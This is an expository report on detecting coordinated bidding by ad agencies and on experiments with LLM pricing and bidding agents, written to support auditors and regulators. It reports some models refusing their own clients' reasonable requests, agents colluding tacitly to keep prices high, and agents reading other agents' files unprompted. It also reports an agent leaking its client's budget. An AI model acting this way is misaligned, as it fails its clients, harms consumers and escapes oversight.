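A large search engine, which the researchers are not allowed to name, gave them records for 71 popular keywords. Each keyword had exactly one active agency, with exactly two clients. The records cover 12 days, one chosen at random from each week of a three-month period around the end of 2010.

For each keyword, Decarolis and colleagues calculated J for the lower-ranked client in every auction, then a 95% confidence interval for the median J. They classed the keyword as competitive if the interval was entirely above zero, boldly coordinated if it was entirely below zero, and cautiously coordinated if it included zero.

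| Class | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Competitive | 32 |
| Cautiously coordinated | 36 |
| Boldly coordinated | 3 |

They therefore detected coordination in 39 of the 71 keywords, or 55%. The evidence is much stronger for the three boldly coordinated keywords than for the other 36. An interval that includes zero may mean that the agency kept J at zero, but it may also mean that the two advertisers had similar values or that the data were too noisy to show a small positive J. This rule counts inconclusive data as coordination, whereas the default in most statistical tests is no coordination.

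Decarolis and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the dependence between auctions for the same keyword on the same day. Accounting for it would probably widen the intervals. Under the rule, wider intervals around the same medians could move keywords from the competitive class to the coordinated one, but never the other way, so worse data could produce more findings of coordination.

As a check, they calculated J for Yahoo auctions from early 2008, when they believe few advertisers used agencies. The median was positive but small, about 0.07, and the median for the 71 keywords combined differed significantly from it. When they used the Yahoo median instead of zero as the dividing line, the share of keywords classed as coordinated rose to 70%. The Yahoo data came from another company and an earlier period, and the researchers had to estimate the quality scores, so differences other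 than agency bidding could explain the gap.

The independent advertisers in the same auctions would be a better comparison group, and they are already in the data. Decarolis and colleagues suggest calculating J for them as future work. If their values of J also clustered around zero, the agency would be an unlikely cause of the clustering.

### The estimated loss of revenue

Decarolis and colleagues estimated what the search engine would have earned from independent bidding on the 36 cautiously coordinated keywords. They inferred the advertisers' values from the bids, then calculated the competitive bids those values would produce. On average, revenue would have been up to 7.9% higher.

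This figure is an upper bound, because the agency's low bid doesn't reveal its client's true value. In the five-bidder example, an analyst who saw the cautious agency's bids could tell only that B's value was between Y's 2 cents and X's 4 cents. If it were 4 cents, competition would bring in 106 cents, 20 more than the 86 the seller received, whereas the true loss is 10. If B's value were 2 cents, the agency would be bidding as B would have alone, and the loss would be zero.

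The study's abstract gives the revenue loss as between 5.3% and 10.4%, but that range is a 95% confidence interval for the average upper bound on the loss. The actual loss could be below 5.3%, and the bids alone can't rule out a loss of zero.

| Average, with actual revenue set at 100 | Actual | Upper bound under competition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by the agency's clients | 33.20 | 35.28 | 2.08 |
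| Payments by independent advertisers | 66.80 | 72.62 | 5.82 |
| Total | 100 | 107.90 | 7.90 |

As in the example, much of the benefit went to advertisers that weren't paying the agency. Lower payments by these independent advertisers accounted for about three quarters of the estimated loss. They paid up to 8% less than they would have under competition, and the agency's clients paid up to 6% less.

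Decarolis and colleagues attribute these three quarters to independent advertisers lowering their own bids. Their figures don't quite show this, because the figures divide the loss by who paid less, not by whose bid fell. In the five-bidder example, X pays less because the agency lowered B's bid, and A pays less because X lowered its own bid.

The estimate also leaves out budgets. If advertisers spend their whole budgets, lower prices let them buy more clicks, and the seller may lose little or no revenue. In the earlier example with three pacing shops, revenue returned to its original level once the outside bidder had adjusted. Decarolis and colleagues argue that budgets aren't a primary concern, because a study that partly allowed for them produced similar estimates of advertisers' values. That similarity gives some support to the estimated values, but less to any estimate of what the advertisers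 would have spent.

### What the study implies for current markets

The bids are now about 16 years old, but Decarolis and colleagues also collected public data on 2,113 popular Google keywords from January 2017. They identified an agency for at least one advertiser on 1,102 of the keywords. On 449 of those (41%), two or more advertisers shared an agency or used agencies in the same network. Agencies therefore often had the opportunity to coordinate bids in 2017, but the public data don't include individual bids, so they can't show how often agencies did so.

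If an agency uses automated bidding and gives the platform only a budget and a target return, the platform's software chooses the bids. Low bids and a negative J could then result from that software, so an auditor would have to examine the budgets and targets the agency submitted. The test also assumes that clients maximise profit, so its implied values would be wrong for clients that want volume.

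Finally, an agency can avoid the test by dividing the market. If it assigns its clients to different keywords, or shows their ads to different audiences, they never bid in the same auction and J can't be calculated. Decarolis and colleagues note that this is less attractive when a page has several positions, because a client that stays out of an auction also gives up the chance of a lower position. Agencies don't always divide the market, since many keywords have two clients of the same agency.

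### Tests of independence and exchangeability

Other researchers have developed statistical tests, called screens, that flag bids for closer investigation. They developed them mainly for public contract auctions, in which firms submit sealed bids and the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid. Governments often publish all the bids afterwards, so an outsider can run the tests.

Bajari and Ye derived two conditions that competitive bids should meet if each firm's private costs are unrelated to the others':

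- **Conditional independence.** After allowing for everything the firms publicly know about costs, one firm's bid should be unrelated to another's.
- **Exchangeability.** A firm should respond to its rivals' costs and not to their identities. If it bids lower when firm 3 is close to the work site, it should do the same when firm 5 is equally close.

A cartel can violate both. If two firms take turns making the serious bid, one bids high whenever the other bids low. Cartel members may also compete less fiercely with each other than with outsiders.

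Bajari and Ye applied the tests to road-surfacing contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998. They used 138 auctions and controlled for each firm's distance from the site, spare capacity and experience in the state. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met at least four times, four failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test. At the 5% significance level they used, about one pair would be expected to fail each test by chance.

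In three of the five pairs, the firms rarely bid in the same auctions and worked mostly in different areas, which left two pairs to examine. Both included firm 2, the largest in the market, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. In one pair, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions, as one would expect if the firms were taking turns. Bajari and Ye asked two industry veterans what profit margins were realistic. Collusion by either pair would have implied margins far above what the veterans considered realistic, so the final analysis strongly favoured competition.

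The tests need every bid, the identity of each bidder and good data on costs. If the observed costs never vary, competition can produce the same bids as a cartel of some of the firms. Missing information can also cause false alarms. Bajari and Ye found many test failures in their early estimates, and contractors pointed out that the estimates left out bidders' familiarity with state regulations. Two firms that use the same subcontractor's quote may also submit related bids without an agreement.

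Advertisers' bids can be correlated even without coordination. Two shoe shops often value the same visitors, and an auditor without the visitor data could not explain the resulting correlation in their bids. Independent pacing can also link the bids, because a high bid by one shop can raise the other's payment and therefore its multiplier.

Careful colluders can pass both tests. In Bajari and Ye's example, all the firms belong to a cartel, and each calculates its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. When bidders are buying, the equivalent is for each to divide its competitive bid by 1.1, which looks exactly like pacing with a multiplier of 0.1. In a second-price auction, an auditor could check whether the budgets justify the lower bids, since a profit maximiser that consistently has money left over has no need to shade its bids. Even then, a client may have under-reported its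 budget on its own initiative.

### Missing close bids

In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) test for non-competitive bidding without using data on costs. They studied about 7,000 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan and found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid. When no other bid is close, the winner could have asked for more and still won.

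The test compares a firm's actual win rate with the rate it would have had at a slightly higher price. A firm that wins 25% of its auctions should expect a 1% price increase to reduce its win rate to 24.75% or less. Otherwise the higher price would bring in more money for less work, whatever the firm's costs.

The test can also use price cuts. In the city of Tsuchiura, where other research had found evidence of collusion, a 2% cut in bids would have raised the average bidder's win rate from 22.6% to 66.2%. For a firm with costs of 100 and a bid of 110, this would more than double expected profit, from 2.3 to 5.2 per auction.

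A firm might have good reason not to cut its price if its costs are very high, or not to raise it if they are very low. Its costs can't be both, so Chassang and colleagues get a stronger result by combining the two tests. If every bid was at least 2.5% above cost, at most 40% of the bids in Tsuchiura could have been competitive, with 95% confidence.

The national data offer some confirmation. Japan's competition authority took action against four bidding rings during the period. In three of them, the gap around the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

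The method allows firms' costs and information to be related in almost any way, so it avoids many of the false alarms in Bajari and Ye's tests. But it requires losing bids as well as winning ones. It also assumes that firms learn the results of past auctions and that winning one contract doesn't affect the cost of the next, so a firm with limited capacity may fail the test without colluding.

A budget has the same effect for advertisers. A client that could profitably win more slots today may hold back to save money for tomorrow, and the test would count its bids as non-competitive. The test would also be unreliable for value maximisers, since they deliberately accept some losses.

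The test is also designed for first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, a large gap below the winning bid is not evidence of coordination, because the winner doesn't pay its own bid. Even in a first-price ad auction, the test requires an assumption about the most a slot could be worth, whereas in procurement the bidders' costs have a natural minimum of zero.

An operator that withdraws its other clients' bids could also pass the test. The representative's bid may be the best possible response to the outside bids, and the other clients have no bids to test.

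### Rotation and concealment

Firms may take turns winning because they are coordinating or because their costs differ. For example, a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) separate the two explanations by looking at auctions where the winning and losing bids were almost equal.

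Adaptive pacing also produces rotation, because it lowers a client's bids after an expensive win. Two shoe shops with separate agencies and tight budgets could alternate wins for weeks without coordination. Comparing near-ties is harder here, because an operator that bids zero for one client leaves no close bids to compare unless it logs the bids it considered.

Firms may also learn to pass a test while continuing to collude. In a field experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi told some Japanese firms that their bids suggested bid rigging, and compared them with a control group. Afterwards, the notified firms' bids no longer failed a test for bid rigging, but other evidence suggested that these firms were still colluding and had begun to hide it. An auditor should therefore obtain bid records from before the agency knew it was under scrutiny.

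## Where AI agents fit the advertising model and where they do not

The software in the advertising papers uses a fixed formula to compute a bid from a value, a budget and a record of past payments. Many newer AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents take written instructions from a client and write a plan, then a bid or a price. To judge whether the advertising results apply to them, an auditor needs to know who operates the agents, what information they have about each other and what their clients want.

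### Three situations that can look alike

Suppose shoe shops A and B both use AI agents, and the agents rarely bid hard against each other. The same company may operate both agents. If so, it knows what each slot is worth to each shop, and it can hold back B's bid so that A pays less. An advertising agency is in the same situation, and the guarantees of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues apply only in this situation.

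The shops may instead have different operators whose agents use the same model. The agents may respond similarly to the same visitor, but nobody compares A's value with B's, chooses a representative or checks what each shop would have earned by bidding independently.

Finally, unrelated agents may have learned that bidding hard leads rivals to retaliate with hard bids later, so they compete less without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. In theory, it lasts only while each agent expects to lose by competing harder. An operator that places both bids can coordinate them without the threat of retaliation.

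A shared model can make coordination harder. Coordinated bidding requires one agent to bid while the others stand aside, so agents that all make the same choice are bad at it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of agents chose where to send jobs. With four of the five models tested, agents that all saw the same record sent nearly every job to the same place. They completed about 6 jobs per group, compared with 7.4 for the best rule under which each agent chooses independently. The agents also fell short without the shared record, so sharing it neither caused nor solved the problem.

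### The model's assumptions

Even when one operator runs all the agents, the claim that every client gains depends on assumptions that fit advertising software better than LLM agents.

| Assumption | With AI agents | Effect on the promise that every client gains | What a detector should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single measurable goal | The client may also care about delivery, quality or risk | A client can lose while its recorded profit rises | Bids that ignore something the client cares about |
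| A hard budget | The limit may be only a written instruction, or the client may add money | The baseline is wrong, and a client may run out early | Jumps in bids that past payments don't explain |
| Known values | The agent may have to estimate them from text | The operator may choose the wrong representative | Different bids for the same item |
| Pooled client information | Confidentiality may prevent it, or shared files may cause it by accident | The algorithms can't run without it, and accidental sharing protects nobody | Related bids even if the operator has no coordination rule |
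| Faithful execution | The agent may misread instructions, reveal secrets or refuse to act | The guarantee covers the formula's bids, not the agent's | Stray bids, and auctions where no client bids |
| A fixed environment | Rivals adapt, and operators replace models | The baseline goes out of date | Sudden changes when an operator updates a model |
| One clear auction rule | Agents may also negotiate or exchange messages | The proofs don't apply | Evidence in messages as well as in bids |

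### A delivery date the operator cannot price

An advertising client describes its goal to bidding software in a few numbers. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023), for example, the software accepts only a value and a budget, so a client with a more complicated goal has to express it through those two numbers. A company buying supplies may have the same problem.

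Suppose an operator runs agents that buy steel for two factories, A and B, in second-price auctions. Half the lots arrive this week and half next month. A lot that arrives this week is worth $100,000 to A, but one that arrives next month is worth only $40,000 because A's production line would stop. B has steel in stock, so every lot is worth $60,000 to it. The outside bid is always $50,000, and neither factory is short of money.

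The operator's system has no field for delivery dates. It records every lot as worth $70,000 to A, which is correct on average. The table shows the results for one prompt lot and one late lot, in thousands of dollars.

| | Independent agents that know the dates | Operator that ignores the dates | Operator that prices the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt lot | A wins at 60 | A wins at 50 | A wins at 50 |
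| Late lot | B wins at 50 | A wins at 50 | B wins at 50 |
| A's profit | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| B's profit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sellers' revenue | 110 | 100 | 100 |

An operator that ignores the dates always chooses A as the representative, because it believes A values every lot more than B does. A saves $10,000 on the prompt lot but loses $10,000 on a late lot it shouldn't have bought, and B loses all its profit.

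The values recorded in the operator's log, however, imply that under independent bidding A would have won both lots at $60,000, for a profit of $20,000, and B would have won nothing. The log therefore shows a gain of $20,000 for A and no loss for B. Hybrid Coordinated Pacing would not correct the mistake, because it relies on the same recorded values.

An auditor could find the problem by checking whether A's bids change with the delivery date, which should matter to A. The evidence is harder to interpret if A's agent reads the date in its instructions and refuses to bid on late lots. A's profit then rises to $50,000, but the operator has already told B's agent not to bid, so an outsider gets the late lot, which B could have bought at a profit. Because neither client bids on it, this looks like deliberate bid suppression.

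An operator can sometimes put a price on such details. *IEMAS* (2026) describes an auction that assigns tasks to AI agents using predictions of each agent's delay, cost and accuracy. The delay predictions were off by about 10% and the cost predictions by about 9%. The steel operator would also have to know what a delay costs each client, and A may never have worked that out.

### Budgets, values and shared information

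A pacing algorithm cannot spend more than its budget, but an LLM agent's budget may be only a sentence in its instructions. *Market-Bench* (2026) tests LLM agents that act for retailers and buy stock in sealed-bid auctions. The instructions tell each agent not to spend more than its funds, and the next message reports whether its latest bid overspent. A real operator should enforce the limit outside the model, for example by having the payment system reject bids that the client can't afford.

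Clients can also change their budgets. A client that adds money halfway through a campaign has already missed slots it could have afforded, and its baseline was too low until then. The change also affects outside bidders, because the number of wins that Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues guarantee a paced outsider depends on its share of all the bidders' money. If a coalition doubled its budget, an outsider that had held a fifth of the money would hold only a ninth, and its guarantee over 10,000 auctions would fall from 1,700 wins to about 810.

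Another weak point is that the J statistic relies on estimating each client's value from its bids. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a test that multiplies every amount of money in a pricing game by 10, which shouldn't change how competitive the outcome is. With the small model Qwen3-8B, prices went from well above the monopoly level to almost exactly that level. If bidding agents are similarly sensitive to units, an auditor can't reliably estimate clients' values from their bids.

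The advertising algorithms also need the operator to pool its clients' information. Confidentiality rules may forbid this, but LLM agents may do it without anyone planning it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that shared a file store but were not told that others used it. In 213 of the 215 simulations where a list of files showed an agent a file written by another, an agent went on to read such a file. In a second version of the experiment, this happened in 280 of 286 simulations.

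The experiment does not establish that the agents intended to coordinate. Even so, if the agents for shops A and B used such a store, A's bid could depend on B's budget even though the operator had promised to keep the two apart. Nobody would be running Hybrid Coordinated Pacing to protect B. An auditor should therefore check both which files each agent can open and whether the operator runs a coordination algorithm.

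### Loyalty to the client

Chen and colleagues' theory treats an agent as a formula that does exactly what the operator specifies. An LLM agent has to interpret its instructions, which may come from both the client and the operator. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses an agent whose operator has secretly told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Under agency law, a human agent's duty of loyalty requires them to pass all the benefits of their work to their client. An instruction to hold back B's bids for A's benefit creates a similar conflict unless B has agreed.

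Agents can also fail their clients without any such instruction. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents withhold useful information from the other side and resist manipulation. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed its client's budget and lease constraints. It also changed its financial advice in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency. Special training lowered small models' leak rate per response by 31 to 44 percentage points, so operators can reduce the problem.

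A leaked budget could be costly in a repeated auction. In the example of 100 auctions, an outsider who knew A's budget could bid just under A's value. A would then pay nearly 10 cents per slot instead of 5, and the outsider would face less competition once A's money ran out.

An agent can also fail its client by being too suspicious. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the other party tried to extract secrets or concessions, and checked whether the agents still carried out their own clients' reasonable requests. Nine models failed in no more than 20% of tests, while three failed in 54% to 75%. Those three rarely leaked anything but often refused their own clients' requests. Better instructions and training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

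Refusals matter under coordinated bidding because the other clients are relying on the representative to bid. If client A's agent refuses after client B has stayed out of the auction, an outsider gets the slot and both clients may lose. Neither loyalty benchmark covers this case, because both test agents against an outside party. The harder conflict for an operator is between two clients it has promised to serve.

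### Pricing agents with separate clients

The best-known experiments on collusion among LLM agents concern sellers rather than bidders. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits. The instructions told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not suggest colluding, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

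In this market, the competitive price is $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92. GPT-4 agents consistently settled above the competitive price. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79. They also replaced some of the GPT-4 agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which led to higher prices. This suggests that the plans influenced the agents' behaviour rather than just describing it.

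Both agents used the same model, so the main experiment could not show whether tacit collusion depends on the agents being similar. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied one difference between agents at a time. In their theory, the incentive to undercut a rival threatens collusion. Suppose a seller earns $12 per period while both prices stay high, $15 in a period when it undercuts its rival, and $10 per period in the price war that follows. Collusion can last only if each seller values next period's profit at least (15 − 12)/(15 − 10), or 60%, as much as this period's. If the rival notices undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to 75%.

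The experiments used a DeepSeek model, with 10 runs of each market. Patient agents were told to weight next period's profit at 95% of today's, while impatient agents were told to ignore future profit. In the test of unequal data, only one agent could see its rival's past prices.

| Market | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
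|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Two patient agents, models of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers should lower that price, and the demand formula gives $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The last column uses these figures. On this comparison, three agents reached the full monopoly price of $2.00, and five agents were still 15% above the competitive price, even though their prices never settled. The reported 3% therefore overstates how close extra competitors bring prices to the competitive level.

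The result for unequal data matters for agencies because a common operator can give all its agents the same data, while sellers with separate operators may lack the information they need to keep prices high. The pair with unequal patience still set prices 10% too high, even though the theory predicts no collusion when one seller ignores the future. This suggests that something other than fear of punishment can raise prices.

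### Mixed models and habits

If sharing a model makes tacit collusion easier, markets with several models should be more competitive. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with the cheapest models from four providers. Four sellers used one model, two models or all four, and each combination ran 20 times. Lee measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

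Same-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Which models were used mattered far more. Markets with only Claude agents scored 0.79, those with only Gemini agents 0.72, and a mixture of the two 0.92, while the market with all four models scored 0.02. None of the seven differences between a mixed market and its same-model counterparts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the results for individual combinations are weaker evidence than the overall comparison.

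*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, it also found that same-model pairs did not collude more than mixed pairs. A competition authority shouldn't assume that using different models makes a market safe, or that a shared model explains high prices.

Lee's results also show why a profit measure can mislead. In markets with only GPT agents, the average price was $2.62, far above the monopoly price of $2.05, and sellers earned little because customers stopped buying. These markets therefore scored −0.15 on the profit measure, which looks highly competitive.

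High prices may also come from habit rather than collusion. To tell the two apart, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price and watched whether its rival responded. Sellers in a cartel keep prices high because they fear such a response. Only one of nine untrained LLM pricing agents punished the cut. Some agents that Tran and Yu trained earned almost full cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, yet never responded when a rival undercut them.

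The exception matters for Fish and colleagues' explanation. They inferred punishment partly from the two firms' prices moving together, but this can happen even if each firm only maximises its current profit. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are a better test. GPT-5.2, running under Fish and colleagues' setup, matched those cuts in full, so at least for that model, there was good reason to expect that cutting prices would start a price war.

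Small choices by the operator can change whether agents keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the Fish experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under one set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they set a new price every period and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and picked prices at random, using probabilities they updated only occasionally. An auditor who tests a model without the operator's actual instructions, data and settings may therefore misjudge whether it will collude.

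### From sellers to buyers with budgets

Most of these agents are sellers setting prices, while the advertising results concern buyers with budgets. A seller may lose customers by raising its price, but it has no budget to exhaust. When a buyer pays less, it can spend the savings on more slots, possibly taking them from another client of the same operator. A 22% rise in sellers' prices is therefore weak evidence of how far coordinated buyers would push prices down, and no evidence of which client would lose slots.

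Fish and colleagues tested two buyers in a repeated first-price auction. The item was always worth the same amount to both, and competition should have driven their profits to about zero. Each buyer's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the buyers were told that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

In the first case, the seller still received about 77% of the item's value. The bidders were far from full collusion, in which they would have taken turns winning at almost no cost and each averaged a profit of 50% of the item's value. They also had no budgets and no common operator, and the tests used GPT-4 in March 2024.

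*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studies a market where five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers all make offers. A unit costs each seller $80 and is worth $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price is $90. When a buyer bids $94 and a seller asks $92, they trade at $93. Because buyers' own bids affect what they pay, the second-price results don't apply.

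| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure for high margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but their total profit was lower on average, although results varied too much between sessions to be sure of a difference. Pressure from a fictional chief executive had the clearest effect on prices, and monitoring did not reduce that effect. The sellers had no operator to check that coordination benefited each of them, and an auditor could not have assumed that it did.

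Mixing models had little clear effect here either. Three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers together traded at an average price of $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers alone and $88.63 for Claude sellers alone.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports small trials in the same two kinds of market with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. In the double auction, all five sellers asked the same price every hour, but only one session was trading above $92 when the researchers began replacing agents or erasing their memories. Identical offers alone are therefore weak evidence of harm. Sellers with erased memories read the public record of trades and matched the last price. In the two-seller pricing game, new agents started near the highest price mentioned in their instructions, which pushed prices up. An auditor who replaces an operator's agents therefore won't necessarily see what independent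 competition would look like.

No published study appears to test budget-limited LLM bidders run by one operator. In *Market-Bench*, each agent buys for its own retailer. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares LLM bidders with simpler strategies in repeated energy auctions, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares LLM bidders with people. Neither paper examines how an operator divides opportunities between clients.

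A direct test would give one operator several clients with different budgets and goals, and run the same auctions with and without coordination. It would report every client's result, measured against everything that client had asked for, including anything the operator had not assigned a value to. It would also have to let the outside bidders adapt.

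## Telling a shared operator from a conspiracy among AI agents

When the agents for shoe shops A and B rarely bid hard against each other, an auditor may not be able to tell from their bids alone whether one agency runs both agents, which may be lawful, or two operators have agreed not to compete.

A sensible order is to begin with the check that rules out the most explanations and leave the most intrusive one until last.

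| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish who operates each agent | Whether one party could choose both bids | Whether it coordinated them |
| 2. Compare bids across agents | Whether bids move together more than public information explains | Why they do |
| 3. Compare conduct with a competitive benchmark | Whether an agent passed up profit that it could have made by competing | Whether it did so by agreement or by mistake |
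| 4. Inspect instructions, data flows and logs | How the operator chose the bids | Anything the operator did not record |

If the first step shows that one agency runs both agents, the auditor no longer needs to look for an agreement between operators and can instead examine how the agency treats its clients and the seller.

### Who operates each agent

The operator is whoever can change an agent's instructions, data or bids. The operator may be someone other than the client named on the account or the company that developed the model. Contracts, billing accounts and login records will usually identify the operator, if the auditor has the power to demand them.

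A marketplace may have only account names to identify bidders, and one operator can open many accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that no current standard guarantees that AI agents can be counted as distinct entities. Some online systems use biometrics or social connections to check that each user is a different person, but these checks don't work for agents, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

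*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese identity system that links each agent to a verified person or a registered organisation. For individuals, one public body knows which person each reference number belongs to, and another knows which agents share that number. The second body can therefore see that two agents belong to the same person without learning the person's name. Registration is voluntary, so an operator with something to hide can choose not to register.

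Even a compulsory register could fail to show that one agency runs the bidding agents of two shops, if each shop registers its own agent. The register would have to list each agent's operator as well as its client.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat verifiable identity as a foundation for any marketplace that several organisations share. Without it, a record of events may point to an agent that belongs to none of the participants.

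Two agents with different operators can still share a source of information. For example, both operators may buy price recommendations from the same vendor, which may use each one's confidential data to advise the other. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors, common price recommendations and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

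### Comparing bids across agents

Like Bajari and Ye's independence test, this step tests for a correlation between the parts of two agents' bids that public information does not explain. A correlation of 0 means the unexplained parts have no linear relationship, and 1 means they move in perfect proportion.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* to measure the effect of a shared model. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three sets of instructions and had the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 rounds of a simulated first-price auction. Agents could see six features of each order, such as its size and urgency. The table shows how the average correlation between two agents varies with how much of this information the auditor takes into account.

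| Information the auditor uses | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, including their combined effects | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

With the most thorough method, a slight correlation remained, but only between agents that shared a model. The first row shows how an auditor with incomplete information would overestimate the correlation.

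The effect is too small to say much about any particular pair. A correlation of 0.053 would take about 1,400 auctions to distinguish from chance at the usual 5% significance level. The correlation also varied widely between developers, from +0.17 to −0.05, and depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The figures above are for a temperature of 0.3. At 0.6, the correlation between agents with the same model was only +0.009, and at 1.0 it was −0.008, neither distinguishable from zero. Many of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current agents may behave differently.

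Ordinary bidders in a real market can be much more alike. Xu and colleagues studied auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain on which firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. They analysed 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. To limit false alarms to 5% of ordinary pairs, a test would need a correlation threshold of about 0.50 to 0.81. Even 0.50 is more than nine times the effect of a shared model in the simulated auction.

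The threshold depends on which pairs count as ordinary. Removing pairs known to share an operator gave a threshold of 0.81. Also removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time gave 0.50. This second figure assumes that such pairs share infrastructure, and it is too low if some of them are real competitors.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Among 55 pairs of builders that met at least 3,000 times, the 95th-percentile correlation was 0.910 over 100 rounds and 0.893 over 3,000. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the bids to break any real connection, it fell from 0.153 over 100 rounds to 0.028 over 3,000, so the high correlations were not due to chance. Builders may have been responding to information that the researchers lacked, since public data left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained.

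A single operator ran both identities in each of the five most suspicious-looking pairs. The paired identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never took the lead from each other, so a test for conspiracies would have flagged them first.

### How many flags are right

Bid correlations are better for finding shared operators than for finding conspiracies. With a threshold of 0.80, Xu and colleagues detected 95.8% of the pairs known to share an operator and flagged 5.4% of the other pairs. Most pairs in a large market don't share an operator, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags.

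Suppose a market has 40 bidding identities. They form 780 pairs, and 24 of those pairs share an operator. The same detection rates would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operator | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| Different operators | 41 | 715 | 756 |
| Total | 64 | 716 | 780 |

Only 23 of the 64 flags, or 36%, are correct. These figures are illustrative, not results from the Ethereum market, where the researchers tested the detector on a separate set of 48 builders. They had operator labels for only half of those builders, so some apparent false alarms may have been unidentified shared operators.

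An auditor would have far more trouble finding a conspiracy. Suppose one of the 756 pairs with different operators is conspiring, and the test flags it. After setting aside the 23 pairs that share an operator, the auditor would still have that pair and about 41 innocent ones, and couldn't tell from the correlations alone which pair was conspiring.

A second check helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If a search of billing records wrongly linked 5% of pairs with different operators, regardless of how they bid, only about 2 of the 41 false flags would remain. A second test based on bids would probably remove fewer, because both tests could wrongly flag two agents that respond to the same hidden information.

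### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on bids to tell a conspiracy from a shared operator. They argue for measuring how many independent decision-makers a market has, which regulators can determine more reliably from public data. If a few operators control most of the bidding, the seller faces less competition than the number of bidders suggests, whether or not anyone has made an agreement.

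Xu and colleagues used the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. They based the shares on how often each bidder had the leading bid in one day's auctions. Four bidders with equal shares would give an index of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The last column converts each index into the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce it.

| Counting rule | Bidders counted | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
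|---|---|---|---|
| Count every identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Combine identities with a known shared operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
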